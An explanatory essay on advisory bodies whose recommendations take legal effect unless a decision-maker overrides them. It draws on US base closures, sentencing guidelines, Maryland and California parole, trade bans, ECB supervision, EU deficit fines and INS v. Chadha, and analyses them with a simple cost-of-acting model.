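# Advisory bodies whose recommendations become binding unless a decision-maker acts: design and record

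## What these bodies are and how they differ from advisers and regulators

Governments often ask a small group of experts to study a question and recommend an answer. Usually officials can ignore the recommendation. Less often, the legislature provides that it will take legal effect on a set date unless an official, a legislature or a court stops it first. Between 1988 and 2005, the United States used this method to choose which military bases to close, and it still uses it to revise its federal sentencing guidelines. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks of the euro area under a similar rule.

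The arrangement has no settled name. Trade lawyers call their version negative consensus, and the European Central Bank calls its own a non-objection procedure. *Recusal Legislating* (Teter 2011), a law review article on the American cases, is so titled because Congress in effect steps aside, as a judge with a conflict of interest would. The general term is default-binding recommendation, meaning one that takes effect unless a named decision-maker stops it.

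### One recommendation in four roles

Suppose a town has a panel of engineers who inspect bridges, and on 1 March the panel recommends closing an old bridge to lorries. The mayor is the decision-maker, who can approve or stop the recommendation. The mayor reads the report and does nothing.

If an advisory panel recommends banning lorries from a bridge, the recommendation has no legal effect unless someone with authority adopts it. Without that, lorries can keep using the bridge, and the mayor does not have to reply to anyone.

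The town might instead treat the closure as an approval-required recommendation, which lapses or waits unless the mayor approves it. If the mayor does nothing, lorries keep using the bridge in this case too. The panel's gain is mostly formal. A complete order now exists, the mayor could bring it into force with one signature, and residents can ask why the mayor has not signed.

If the recommendation were binding by default and the mayor had 30 days to respond, the bridge would close to lorries on 31 March unless the mayor said before then that it should stay open.

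Finally, the panel might be a binding body, as many regulators are. Its decisions take effect on its own authority, and the mayor ordinarily cannot set them aside.

The engineers and their report are the same in each case, and the roles differ mainly in what happens when nobody acts. If the mayor does nothing, the bridge stays open under an advisory or approval-required recommendation and closes under a default-binding one. It would also close under a binding decision, and only a mayor who objected would notice the difference. A mayor with firm views gets the same result under an approval rule as under a default-binding one, but the result differs if the mayor is busy, undecided or reluctant to be seen choosing.

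One body can hold several roles at once, because its role can differ from one decision to another. The Maryland Parole Commission held three from 2011 to 2021, as the Maryland Department of Legislative Services explains in *Correctional Services* (2021). For most people in state prisons, the Commission's grant of parole was final. For a person serving life, parole generally needed the governor's approval. But if that person had served 25 years, not counting time off for good conduct and similar credits, the Commission sent its decision to the governor, and parole took effect after 180 days unless the governor disapproved it in writing. In 2021, lawmakers removed the governor from the regular parole process, as The Baltimore Banner notes.

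A recommendation can also require approval at one stage and become binding by default at the next. The base-closure list needed the President's approval before it went to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015), in *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure*. Once it reached Congress, it became binding unless Congress acted.

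### Five questions that describe any such body

Five questions are enough to describe the design of any of these bodies:

1. Who recommends?
2. Who can stop the recommendation?
3. How many people or institutions must agree to stop it?
4. By when must they act?
5. Can they amend it, or only accept or reject it?

An override is an act that stops or changes a default-binding recommendation. The override threshold is the number of people or institutions who must agree to it, and the review window is the fixed period in which they may act. A package rule requires the decision-maker to accept or reject a set of recommendations as a whole.

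Even who can stop a recommendation can be hard to establish, and two courts disagreed about this for the US Preventive Services Task Force. The Task Force is a panel of clinicians and scientists that grades preventive medical services, and private insurers must cover those it grades A or B, according to the health policy organisation KFF. *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements*, from the Congressional Research Service, quotes a federal appeals court's holding that the members exercised this power "without any review by a higher-ranking officer". That would make the Task Force a binding body. In 2025 the Supreme Court disagreed. *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports the majority's view that the Secretary of Health and Human Services can remove members at will and block their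 recommendations before they take effect. On that reading, the recommendations are default-binding.

The effect of an override threshold depends on what is being voted on. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), panels of experts report on trade disputes to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all member governments sit. That body decides by consensus, according to the official text of the rules on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. Under the system that the WTO replaced in 1995, governments needed a consensus to adopt a report, so the losing side could block it. They now need a consensus to reject a report, which the winning side can be relied on to prevent.

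Review windows in these cases run from 48 hours to 180 days. Congress had 45 days to consider base closures, not counting recesses of more than three days, so the actual period could be much longer. The Preventive Services Task Force has no review window in the usual sense. Insurers must generally cover a newly recommended service in plan years that begin one year after the change, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The ACA Preventive Services Coverage Requirement*, and the Secretary can act during that interval.

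The power to amend varies just as much. Congress could only reject the base-closure list as a whole. It can, however, modify or strike out a single change to the sentencing guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2023). The European Central Bank uses both designs. Its Supervisory Board drafts decisions on individual banks, and its highest body, the Governing Council, can send those drafts back but cannot modify them, according to Banco de España's *How decisions are taken*. When the Board proposes measures against system-wide financial risks, the Council may "endorse, object to or amend" them under the rules of procedure in the European Central Bank's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume III* (2026).

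The table gives the answers for seven cases. The Maryland row describes the rule in force from 2011 to 2021 for people who had served 25 years of a life sentence. Rules on lawyers' discipline differ between American states, so the row on them describes a common pattern, in which the board's recommendation becomes the court's order if nobody objects in time.

| Who recommends | Who can stop it | How many must agree | By when | Can they amend it? |
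|---|---|---|---|---|
| US base-closure commission, with the President's approval | Congress | A majority of each chamber and the President, or two-thirds of each chamber after a veto | 45 days, or the end of the session if sooner | No |
| US Sentencing Commission | Congress | The same as for any statute: both chambers and the President, or two-thirds of each chamber after a veto | 180 days; changes sent by 1 May take effect on 1 November | Yes |
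| WTO dispute panel | Dispute Settlement Body | Every government present, including the winner | 60 days after the report circulates, unless a party appeals | No |
| European Central Bank Supervisory Board (decisions on individual banks) | Governing Council | A majority of its voting members | At most 10 working days; 48 hours in emergencies | No, but they can return it with written reasons |
| Maryland Parole Commission | Governor | One person | 180 days | No |
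| US Preventive Services Task Force | Secretary of Health and Human Services | One person | Before the duty to cover the service begins | They can block or delay it; a power to rewrite it is not established |
| Lawyers' disciplinary board | The state's highest court | A majority of the judges | Set by each state's rules | Usually yes |

How a recommendation takes effect does not determine how much force it has afterwards. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2016) gave 1 November as the date that year's guideline changes would take effect "absent congressional action to the contrary". But the guidelines are now advisory, so judges start from them and may depart from them.

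### Why legislators choose the form

Deadlock best explains the American cases. A bill in Congress has to get past a committee chair, votes in two chambers, possible delay by a single senator, and the President. Members also have little to gain from a law that helps the whole country slightly but badly hurts their own district, as closing a military base does. Teter recounts that during the 1988 debate, Representative Jon Kyl said of Congress that "we do not have the political courage" to vote against local interests. When a recommendation to close a base takes effect unless Congress acts, the obstacles to passing a bill instead hinder the people trying to save the base.

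Members of Congress considered requiring their own approval for the base-closure list, but decided that this would not solve the problem they had started with. Teter adds that commissioners who needed a favourable vote would have had to consider who would vote for the list when choosing bases, rather than military efficiency alone. This second argument seems to me the better one, since it applies even when the vote would have succeeded.

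The reason people usually give first for creating these bodies is expertise. In a 1989 case about the Sentencing Commission, the Supreme Court described setting penalties for hundreds of crimes as an "intricate, labor-intensive task" well suited to an expert body. Expertise explains why a legislature consults experts, but not why it gives their recommendations legal force, since purely advisory bodies supply expertise too. The rest of the explanation is that legislators often leave good advice unused. Teter gives the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose work Congress praised while most of its policy recommendations languished.

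These bodies also help legislators avoid blame, as some openly admitted. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas joked that if the commission chose a base in his state, he could plead for it in Washington, then lie down in front of the bulldozers and have an aide drag him clear at the last moment. The base would still close, but voters would remember that he had fought for them. The burden of acting, meaning the time, votes, blame or effort involved in doing something instead of staying silent, falls on whoever wants to interfere, while everyone else can let the deadline pass.

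All of these reasons would favour a fully binding body at least as strongly. Legislators stop short of creating one because they want to keep a political check, and sometimes because the law requires them to. In the Preventive Services case, the challengers argued that officials whose decisions no superior reviews must be appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, as Task Force members were not. The challenge failed partly because the Secretary could block the Task Force's recommendations.

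Teter considers the form suitable only where legislators already agree that something must be done, and broadly on what, but cannot bring themselves to do it. Only four kinds of decision meet that test: taking away existing benefits, placing burdens on particular places or groups, granting benefits that are deserved but unpopular, and routine upkeep of technical rules.

### The objection about accountability

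Critics object that these bodies let elected officials avoid answering for decisions. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod has made the same complaint about delegation in general, arguing that legislators take credit for a law's benefits and let unelected officials take the blame for its burdens.

The basic reply is that elected officials can still stop the recommendation, and voters can hold them to account if they don't. Teter goes further, arguing that the default only reverses the direction of political pressure and leaves legislators as answerable for a veto as for an approval.

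From 1967 a commission proposed pay levels for members of Congress every four years. The President sent proposals to Congress, and they took effect unless Congress disapproved. In December 1988 the commission recommended a rise of 51 per cent, and President Reagan endorsed it. The Speaker of the House, Jim Wright, scheduled almost no business for the first month of the new session, then planned a vote on scaling back the rise for the day after it took effect. Congressional offices received large numbers of calls and letters. The Senate voted to reject the rise, and opponents in the House defeated an attempt to adjourn. On 7 February 1989, a day before the deadline, the House rejected the rise by 380 votes to 48. Later that year Congress changed the rule so that future proposals would need a recorded vote of approval in each chamber. When Teter wrote in 2011, no president had appointed a commission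 under the new rule.

Both the override and the evasion were therefore real. The reply is convincing when the public is watching and the decision-maker can act easily, as with a pay rise that voters understood. It is much weaker for a technical rule that few people follow, or where an override needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Teter's claim that legislators remain equally answerable is hard to reconcile with his own observation that Congress designs these laws to make an override difficult. For example, a legislator who votes to save a base and loses is not held accountable for its closure.

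Legislators now face the same choice over AI. Proposals from 2026 for reviewing AI models before release differ on whether the reviewer may block it. A default-binding review would be a middle course, in which the reviewer's objection holds unless a named official lifts it by a deadline.

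## What happens when the decision-maker does nothing

A rule that makes recommendations binding by default changes the result only when a decision-maker could stop a recommendation but lets it pass. How often that happens depends on how strongly the decision-maker feels about the outcome and how much trouble it is to act.

### The cost-of-acting model

A simple model uses two numbers. The first, d, is the decision-maker's net gain if the recommendation takes effect, compared with the status quo. It covers everything the decision-maker cares about, including the public benefit, votes and later blame, and is negative if he or she dislikes the recommendation. The second, k, is the burden of acting itself, measured in the same units.

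Under an approval rule, the decision-maker incurs k to obtain d, so signing is worthwhile only if d is greater than k. Under a default-binding rule, the decision-maker incurs k to avoid the recommendation, which is worthwhile only if the harm is greater than k, meaning d is below −k. Otherwise the recommendation takes effect, so the two rules give different results only when d lies between −k and k.

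Suppose that k is 3 and that five recommendations arrive.

| Value of d | If approval is required | If binding by default |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Takes effect | Takes effect |
| 2 | Lapses | Takes effect |
| −1 | Lapses | Takes effect |
| −2 | Lapses | Takes effect |
| −6 | Lapses | Decision-maker blocks it |

One of the five recommendations takes effect under the approval rule and four under the default-binding rule. The decision-maker mildly favours the recommendation worth 2 but would not have got round to signing it, so the default-binding rule benefits the decision-maker in this case. The recommendations worth −1 and −2 take effect against the decision-maker's wishes because objecting is not worth the trouble. People who defend the rule as a cure for inertia have the first case in mind, while those who complain that experts are governing are thinking of the other two.

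A higher k makes the default matter more. If k were 7, none of the five recommendations would take effect under the approval rule, and all five would if recommendations were binding unless overridden. Requiring many people to agree to an override is one way to raise k, but only for blocking a recommendation.

In practice, signing may be harder than refusing, or the reverse. Suppose signing still carries a burden of 3, but refusing carries a burden of only 0.5 because it is popular and needs no explanation. Under the default-binding rule, the decision-maker then lets through the recommendations worth 5 and 2 and blocks the other three. Changing the default now saves one recommendation that would otherwise lapse, instead of three.

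The effect of a default-binding rule also depends on what people blame the decision-maker for. Suppose a released prisoner commits a crime. If voters would blame the governor only for signing the release, the blame is part of k, and the rule removes it. If they would blame the governor for letting the release happen at all, the blame is part of d and remains whatever the default. The hope that these bodies will free politicians to accept unpopular advice depends on voters assigning blame in the first way.

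### What research on vetoes and defaults adds

Economists have studied the related question of when a boss should leave a decision to a better-informed subordinate. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein assumed that the two have somewhat different aims. If the boss keeps the decision and only asks for advice, the subordinate slants the advice and some of the information is lost. Dessein found that the boss does better to hand over the decision if the gap between their aims is small compared with the boss's uncertainty. Unless their aims differ sharply, keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off than handing over the decision outright, because a subordinate facing a veto proposes what will survive it.

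Tymofiy Mylovanov was more favourable to vetoes in *Veto-based delegation* (2008). In his model, a boss with a veto can do as well as one who sets the best possible limits on a subordinate's choices, provided the boss with the veto can fix in advance what happens after using it. Mylovanov calls that outcome the default, meaning the result of a refusal, not of silence.

Both models assume that the decision-maker loses nothing by vetoing. With k at zero, the band between −k and k disappears, and it makes no difference whether silence counts as a yes or a no. But Dessein's result suggests that it may be useful for the decision-maker to lose a little by vetoing, because experts then have less need to guess what the decision-maker will tolerate. Teter makes a practical version of the same point in arguing that base-closure commissioners would have chosen bases with votes in mind.

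Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein measured how defaults affect individuals in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), which asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82 per cent did. Some likely causes of the difference, such as inattention and a reluctance to take responsibility for an unpleasant choice, also apply to officials. But the people in the experiment were answering a hypothetical question with nobody pressing them, and some may have read the default as a hint about what was normal. A governor has lawyers and campaigners on both sides to point out the deadline. The gap of 40 percentage points is therefore a poor guide to how much a new default would change official decisions.

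### Maryland's 2011 deadline

Maryland comes close to a direct test of the default's effect, because the same Parole Commission sent cases to the same governor, Martin O'Malley, before and after the legislature changed the default.

In the 25 years before 1995, three Maryland governors paroled 181 people serving life sentences, according to The Intercept's *A GOP Governor Has a Chance to Fix a Blue State's Draconian Approach*. In 1993 Rodney Stokes, who was serving life and had been on work release, killed his former girlfriend and himself. Two years later Governor Parris Glendening announced that he would parole nobody serving life unless they were very old or terminally ill. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2011), the state's highest court held that the governor had full discretion to refuse parole, though the Commission still had to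 forward its files. Between 1995 and 2011, no one serving life received ordinary parole.

O'Malley took office in 2007 and for years did not answer the recommendations he received. Under the approval rule, his silence kept people in prison just as a refusal would have, but he did not have to sign a decision. The 2011 law removed that option for parole cases where the person had served 25 years. For those already awaiting his decision, the 180 days began on 1 October 2011.

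According to CBS News' *O'Malley Won't Veto Bill On Parole Decision Time*, O'Malley wrote to the Speaker of the House of Delegates that 180 days was enough time for a review, but that the public would be better served if silence meant denial. He then let the bill become law without his signature. His handling of the bill fits the middle band in the model, since he disliked part of it but not enough to veto it.

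The law covered fewer of the waiting cases than its supporters' accounts suggest. Its new deadline applied only to parole, which is supervised release, and not to commutation, in which the governor replaces a sentence with a lighter one. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services counted 50 cases awaiting O'Malley's decision in early 2011, of which 42 were recommendations for commutation and eight were for parole. In *Still Blocking the Exit*, Lomax and Kumar, two campaigners for parole reform, count 79 recommendations from 2006 until they wrote: 66 for commutation, five for ordinary parole and eight for medical parole, which has its own procedure. On either count, only about one case in six concerned parole of any kind.

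O'Malley rejected nearly all of the recommendations. He rejected seven commutations on 17 March 2011, which Lomax and Kumar say was the day of the hearing on the bill. In 2012 he rejected dozens of the remaining cases and commuted three sentences. Lomax and Kumar report that all eight requests for medical parole failed, but The Intercept says he granted two. Neither source records any ordinary parole during his eight years in office.

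This is what the model predicts when d is far below zero. After Maryland moved from an approval rule to a default-binding one, the governor refused recommendations instead of leaving them unanswered, and the number of ordinary paroles stayed at zero. Refusing also took little effort. The governor could reject cases in bulk, he had full discretion, and Maryland governors typically gave no explanation, according to The Intercept. Because k was so small, few recommendations could fall in the range where the default decides the outcome.

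The refusals of commutation fit the model less well. The deadline did not apply to those cases, so O'Malley could have left them unanswered at no legal risk, but he decided them too. The legislature's attention had probably made it embarrassing to leave them undecided. If so, the publicity around the law did more to clear the backlog than its default did.

A prompt refusal may have been worse than waiting for some prisoners. The Commission recommended Calvin Ash for release in 2004, after 32 years in prison. O'Malley refused in 2011, and Ash told a newspaper columnist that he had been advised not to try again while O'Malley was governor. If others received the same advice, O'Malley's refusals also reduced the number of later recommendations. The model omits this effect because it treats the list of recommendations as fixed.

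A governor's d can be very low even when the prisoner is unlikely to reoffend, because a successful release brings the governor little credit and one like Stokes's can shape policy for decades. In 2012 Maryland's highest court found that juries in the 1970s had received faulty instructions, which opened the way to new trials for more than 200 people. About 75 of them, all of whom had been serving life, had gone home by the time Lomax and Kumar wrote. The Commission had recommended releasing at least 17 of those 75, and O'Malley had refused. The Intercept cites a later estimate by the Justice Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group, that fewer than 3 per cent of some 200 people freed after the ruling had reoffended.

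O'Malley's successor, Larry Hogan, worked under the same 180-day rule and granted slightly more releases. In his first three years he approved two of nine parole requests and granted seven commutations, according to his chief counsel. Hogan opposed a 2017 bill to remove the governor from the process, objecting to giving the decision to "a nameless board with no accountability to voters".

The legislature passed such a bill in 2021 and Hogan vetoed it. On 7 December lawmakers overrode him by 92 votes to 46 in the House and 31 to 16 in the Senate, according to Dye in *Maryland Strips Governor's Power to Overturn Parole Decisions*. The Commission's decisions on people serving life became binding, ten years after lawmakers had tried to solve the problem by changing the default. Lawmakers also made parole harder to win. At least six of the ten commissioners must now agree, rather than a majority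 of those at a meeting, and people convicted from October 2021 must serve 20 years instead of 15 before they are eligible. Any change in the number of releases since then reflects these conditions as well as the governor's removal from the decision.

### California's governors under a single default

When California's parole board grants release to someone serving life for murder, the governor can let the decision stand or keep the person in prison, as the Los Angeles Times' *More Killers Gaining Parole* explains. The board's decision was binding by default throughout the period described here, so the California record shows how much results can vary under one default but not how different defaults compare. The table gives the share of these grants that each governor upheld, using figures from the governor's office reported in Egelko (2011), *Brown paroles more lifers than did predecessors*.

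| Governor | Period | Share of grants upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Wilson | 1991–1999 | 73% |
| Gray Davis | 1999–2003 | 2% |
| Arnold Schwarzenegger | 2003–2011 | 30% |
| Jerry Brown | January to April 2011 | 81% |

Other counts are close to these. Davis let nine of 374 grants stand and Schwarzenegger let 27 per cent stand, according to Davis Vanguard's *Bee Editorial Calls on California to Reconsider Proposition 89* (2011). Brown's approval rate also stayed close to his early figure as the cases accumulated. In 2012 he reversed 91 grants and let 377 stand, some with new release dates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brown continues pattern of affirming majority of murder parole cases* (2013). Prison Legal News later reported that he had approved 82 per cent of 1,590 cases.

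It is harder for a California governor to stop a release than it was for a governor of Maryland. An eligible prisoner in California has a right to parole unless releasing them now would put the public at unreasonable risk, according to the California Governor's Office's *Parole*. The governor must also account for each reversal. Newsom's latest annual collection, *Executive Report on Parole* (2026), sets out the facts of the crime in each case beneath a form with options to affirm, modify or reverse the grant. Courts can order a governor to reconsider a reversal, as happened with one of Davis's that the evidence did not fully support, according to Dannenberg's *California's New Governor Must Reconsider Former Governor's Parole Reversal*. The prisoner in that case had argued that Davis had a blanket policy against parole. Davis reversed 365 grants, according to the Davis Vanguard's figures.

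The law changed somewhat in 2008, when a ruling of the state's supreme court required evidence that a prisoner was still dangerous. Levin, writing for the broadcaster KQED, says the ruling changed how both the board and the governor's office treated these cases. It made reversals harder to justify for Brown than for Davis, which probably explains part of the gap between them. Wilson upheld 73 per cent of grants and Davis 2 per cent, but the ruling cannot explain that gap because both had left office before it.

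The cases may also have differed in strength. Davis received 374 grants in nearly five years, fewer than Brown decided in 2012 alone, and a board that releases more people may be sending the governor weaker cases. If so, Davis was reversing stronger cases than Brown was, and the percentages understate how much the two men's attitudes differed.

Counts of reversals are available for the current governor, Gavin Newsom, but a comparable rate is not. Scott (2019) reports in *Governor Gavin Newsom reversed 46 parole grants* that he had stopped 46 paroles for murder by autumn 2019, compared with Brown's 28 in all of 2018. Such counts are hard to interpret without the number of grants. Brown reversed 133 grants in 2014, more than in any other year, but Levin notes that his reversal rate in murder cases never passed 20 per cent, so he must have received at least 665 grants that year. The board made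 1,150 grants for all crimes in 2024, according to the Board of Parole Hearings' *2024 Report of Significant Events* (2025).

The same report suggests that most of the people released were safe to release. Of 6,220 people freed from life sentences after a board grant between mid-2011 and mid-2020, 30 were convicted of a felony against another person within three years. No governor had stopped these releases, so the figures cannot show how those who stayed in prison would have behaved.

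A default-binding rule may still have helped Brown. Under an approval rule, he would have had to sign 377 releases of people convicted of murder to produce the same result in 2012, and he might have refused to sign some of them. It is impossible to tell from the record how many, because he did not govern under an approval rule.

### Import bans and import relief

The US International Trade Commission, an independent agency with six commissioners, recommends two kinds of trade restriction to the President. If the President does nothing, one kind takes effect and the other does not. Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 covers unfair imports, most often goods that infringe an American patent. If the Commission finds a violation, it can order a ban, which becomes final after 60 days unless the President disapproves it for policy reasons. Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers fair imports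 that arrive in such quantities that they seriously injure an American industry. The Commission recommends tariffs, quotas or other relief, but no relief takes effect unless the President grants it.

Presidents have blocked very few patent bans. *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists six disapprovals, five between 1978 and 1987 and the latest in 2013. Its case statistics run to 2022. An exact override rate would require the total number of orders. But the Commission has completed about 60 patent investigations a year since 2010, so six disapprovals would be a small share even if only a small fraction of those investigations ended in a ban.

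Presidents have refused import relief much more often. The Congressional Research Service's *Safeguards* (2021) covers 75 investigations between 1975 and 2018. The Commission's finding was negative in 33, which left 42 for the President to decide. Presidents granted some relief in 28 of those, or two-thirds, and none in 14. In six of the 28, the only relief was adjustment assistance, which helps firms and workers adapt, so Presidents granted other relief in 22 of the 42 cases, just over half. They may have accepted the Commission's remedy in even fewer cases, because a President who grants relief can change the remedy.

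The two kinds of case are too different to attribute the difference in outcomes to the default. A patent ban follows a trial-like hearing and usually falls on particular companies that have broken the law. Import relief can raise prices for every buyer of a product and provoke other countries whose exporters have done nothing wrong. Under Section 201, the President must weigh these effects along with national economic and security interests. A President's d is therefore likely to be lower in import relief cases, whatever the default.

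Doing nothing also has consequences under Section 201. A President who decides to do nothing must report the reasons to Congress in writing the same day, and Congress then has 90 days to enact a resolution that puts the Commission's own remedy into force. The 14 refusals were therefore decisions that presidents had to explain, unlike O'Malley's unanswered files.

The history of patent bans allows a better comparison, because Congress changed the default while the subject stayed the same. Until 1974 the Commission only advised the President, who could accept its findings, reject them or make new ones (Bressers 2015, *A presidential remedy under administrative control*). Even then, presidents nearly always agreed with it. *Intellectual Property Investigations*, by Adduci, Hamblin and colleagues, reports that the Commission recommended four bans between 1922 and 1930, all of which the President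 approved. It lists six more bans that presidents issued between 1935 and 1974, some of them temporary, and one recommendation that the President declined in 1962.

Presidents were thus already accepting these recommendations at a high rate before the default changed, so the new rule could raise that rate only a little. In the model, d was usually above k. Maryland was at the other extreme, with d usually below −k. The new default changed few outcomes in both cases.

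Congress had other reasons for the change. Early cases took three years on average, partly because companies often had to argue the same points before both the Commission and the President's representatives. Lawyers who testified in the 1970s thought the President's involvement was not worth the effort, while the Senate Finance Committee worried about the effect of bans on foreign relations. The 60-day rule was a compromise between these views. The President kept a veto for policy reasons but could no longer overturn a finding that the law had been broken.

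A low override rate can come from neglect as well as agreement, but the 2013 disapproval suggests that someone was reading the orders. President Bush had delegated the power to the US Trade Representative in 2005, which should have made it easier to use, since a trade office can study a patent dispute more easily than a President can. In August 2013 the Trade Representative, Michael Froman, blocked a ban that Samsung had won on some Apple devices, one day before it was due to take effect, according to Crowell & Moring's *Obama Administration Vetoes ITC Ban on iPhones and iPads*. He was concerned that Samsung's patent covered part of an industry standard, which gave Samsung unusual leverage over competitors. Two months later he declined to block a ban that Apple had won against Samsung, and noted that no such patents were involved. His letter in the first case, which WIPO reproduces, lists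 three ways to deal with an order: approving it, disapproving it or taking no action.

The new default may have affected companies deciding whether to bring a case more than it affected presidents. Adduci and colleagues cite two practitioners who wrote that presidential involvement and slow procedures had put many companies off using the law in the early 1970s. Before the 1974 reform, the Commission had opened only 35 full investigations under the law, fewer than it now completes in a typical year. Much of the increase has other causes, including rising imports and a 1988 amendment that ended the need for patent owners to prove injury.

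## How many people must agree to stop a recommendation

The threshold for overriding a recommendation may be, in rising order, one official, a majority, a qualified majority, a new statute or unanimity. A governor of Maryland could stop a parole alone, as a President can with an import ban. Blocking a change to the sentencing guidelines takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually the President's agreement too.

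### Whose vote decides

The cost-of-acting model also applies to a group. Suppose the members are ranked from most opposed to the recommendation to most favourable, and an override needs m votes. The override succeeds only if the member in position m wants to act, which requires d to be below −k for that member. Everyone ranked above then wants to act too, so the override has the votes it needs.

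Suppose that five council members value a recommendation at −6, −4, −2, 1 and 5, and that voting to stop it carries a burden of 1 for each of them.

| Votes needed to stop it | Value of d for the deciding member | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | Council blocks it |
| 3 (majority) | −2 | Council blocks it |
| 4 (qualified majority) | 1 | Takes effect |
| 5 (unanimity) | 5 | Takes effect |

If three of a council's five members want to stop a recommendation, they succeed when the rule requires three votes and fail when it requires four. Real councils are less predictable, because members trade votes and a determined minority can sometimes win over a colleague who does not much care.

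The threshold makes no difference when the members agree. If all five valued the recommendation at −4, they would stop it even under a unanimity rule. But if one member is certain to favour it, the others cannot stop it under that rule, however much they dislike it.

### A majority: bank supervision in the euro area

The Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) needs a majority of its voting members to object to a draft decision on a bank. The European Union's treaties make the Council the ECB's highest decision-making body, so the legislators who created the Supervisory Board in 2013 could not give the Board the last word. Under the non-objection procedure, the Board's specialists settle most cases, while the Council keeps formal authority.

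The ECB (2026) counted 2,549 decisions on individual banks in 2025. Managers took 1,395 of them under delegated powers. The Governing Council adopted the other 1,154, about 22 a week, under the non-objection procedure, in which the Supervisory Board's draft is adopted unless the Council objects. Nearly half of the 2,549 decisions concerned whether people were fit to run a bank. The total also includes 128 operations, such as opening a branch, that the ECB approved by letting a legal deadline pass.

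The ECB's account of these decisions does not include the number of objections. A Mediation Panel resolves disputes when a national supervisor contests an objection by the Council, and nobody needed it in 2025. This is weak evidence that objections are rare, because an objection that every national supervisor accepted would never reach the panel.

If objections are indeed rare, the threshold is probably not the reason, because a majority is not hard to assemble among people who meet regularly. The volume of drafts matters more, since few central bank governors can master 22 supervisory files a week. Many of the Supervisory Board's national members also work for the central banks whose governors sit on the Council, so a governor who dislikes a proposal can often raise the problem through a colleague before the draft is final.

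### A qualified majority: fines for budget deficits

The European Union can fine euro area governments that run excessive deficits and do too little to correct them. The European Commission, the Union's executive, recommends each step, and the Council of national finance ministers decides. Until 2011 the Council could impose a fine only if a qualified majority voted for it. A qualified majority usually means at least 55 per cent of governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population.

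Ministers were reluctant to vote against each other. In November 2003 the Commission recommended tougher steps against France and Germany, which had both exceeded the deficit limit. Neither recommendation won enough votes, and the Council put the proceedings on hold.

In 2011 the Union changed the rule so that a fine the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. Lawyers call this reverse qualified majority voting. Only euro area governments vote, and the government facing the fine does not. Governments representing just over 35 per cent of the voting countries' population could block a fine under the old rule by withholding their support, whereas a group of that size can now keep a fine in place.

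Spain and Portugal tested the rule in 2016. On 12 July the Council agreed with the Commission that neither country had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of the country's annual output, though it could propose a smaller one or none. Both governments asked for leniency, and on 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling the fines. In August the Council accepted the recommendation and gave both countries more time.

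The Commission therefore removed the penalty itself. The finance ministers never had to assemble a qualified majority to block a fine, because the Commission recommended a fine of zero. The voting rule also made that leniency harder to overturn, since a minister who wanted to punish Spain would have needed a qualified majority to replace zero with a higher figure.

A high override threshold does little good when the recommendation itself is weak. The reformers had tried to stop governments from protecting one another in the Council, but governments that want to avoid a fine now have more reason to lobby the Commission, and each government nominates one of the Commission's members. One episode can't show how much such pressure mattered in 2016, and the Commission also had economic arguments for leniency.

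### A new statute: what the Chadha case did to Congress

Congress once had an easier way to stop decisions it had delegated. From the 1930s, it wrote laws that let an official or agency act unless one chamber, or both, passed a resolution of disapproval, known as a legislative veto. The resolution did not go to the President.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974. By law, the suspension would stand unless either chamber of Congress voted against it. In December 1975 the House of Representatives passed a resolution against Chadha and five others, without a recorded vote.

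The Court ruled for Chadha, reasoning that the resolution was legislation because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass legislation and present it to the President, but only the House had passed this resolution, and it was never presented to the President. Two weeks later the Court also upheld a ruling against a veto by both chambers, since that too bypassed the President.

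Justice Byron White dissented, counting nearly 200 laws with similar provisions. He argued that the legislative veto had allowed Congress to delegate difficult work without losing control of it. Without the veto, he said, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or hand over the power without that control. The majority answered that convenience could not excuse departing from the Constitution's procedure.

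*Chadha* sharply raised the number of votes Congress needs to stop a recommendation. Before the ruling, a single chamber could stop a decision with 218 votes in the House or 51 in the Senate, if every member was present. Congress must now pass a statute, which requires a majority in both chambers and the President's signature. If the President vetoes it, supporters need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a President backed by 34 senators can protect the recommendation. Senators can also delay most bills unless 60 of them vote to end debate.

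Congress can still make a recommendation wait while members consider it, and the Court expressly distinguished such waiting periods from the veto it struck down. Congress can also require its own approval by statute before a recommendation takes effect. But it can no longer let recommendations take effect by default while allowing one chamber to stop them. It must therefore either let them take effect by default, which makes them hard to stop, or require approval by statute, which is hard to obtain.

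### The sentencing guidelines since 1987

Congress created the Sentencing Commission in 1984, a year after *Chadha*, and allowed its amendments to be stopped only by a statute enacted before they take effect, normally on 1 November. Congress has no fast-track procedure for rejecting them, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a bill to stop one faces the same obstacles as any other bill.

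Congress has used this power once. It rejected two amendments in 1995, out of more than 800 that the Commission proposed between 1987 and 2024, according to Sidhu and Wilhelm's *Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025). The Commission's numbering reached at least 836 in 2025. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) adds seven more, sent to Congress on 30 April 2026 to take effect on 1 November. That makes at least 843 amendments, of which Congress has rejected about a quarter of 1 per cent.

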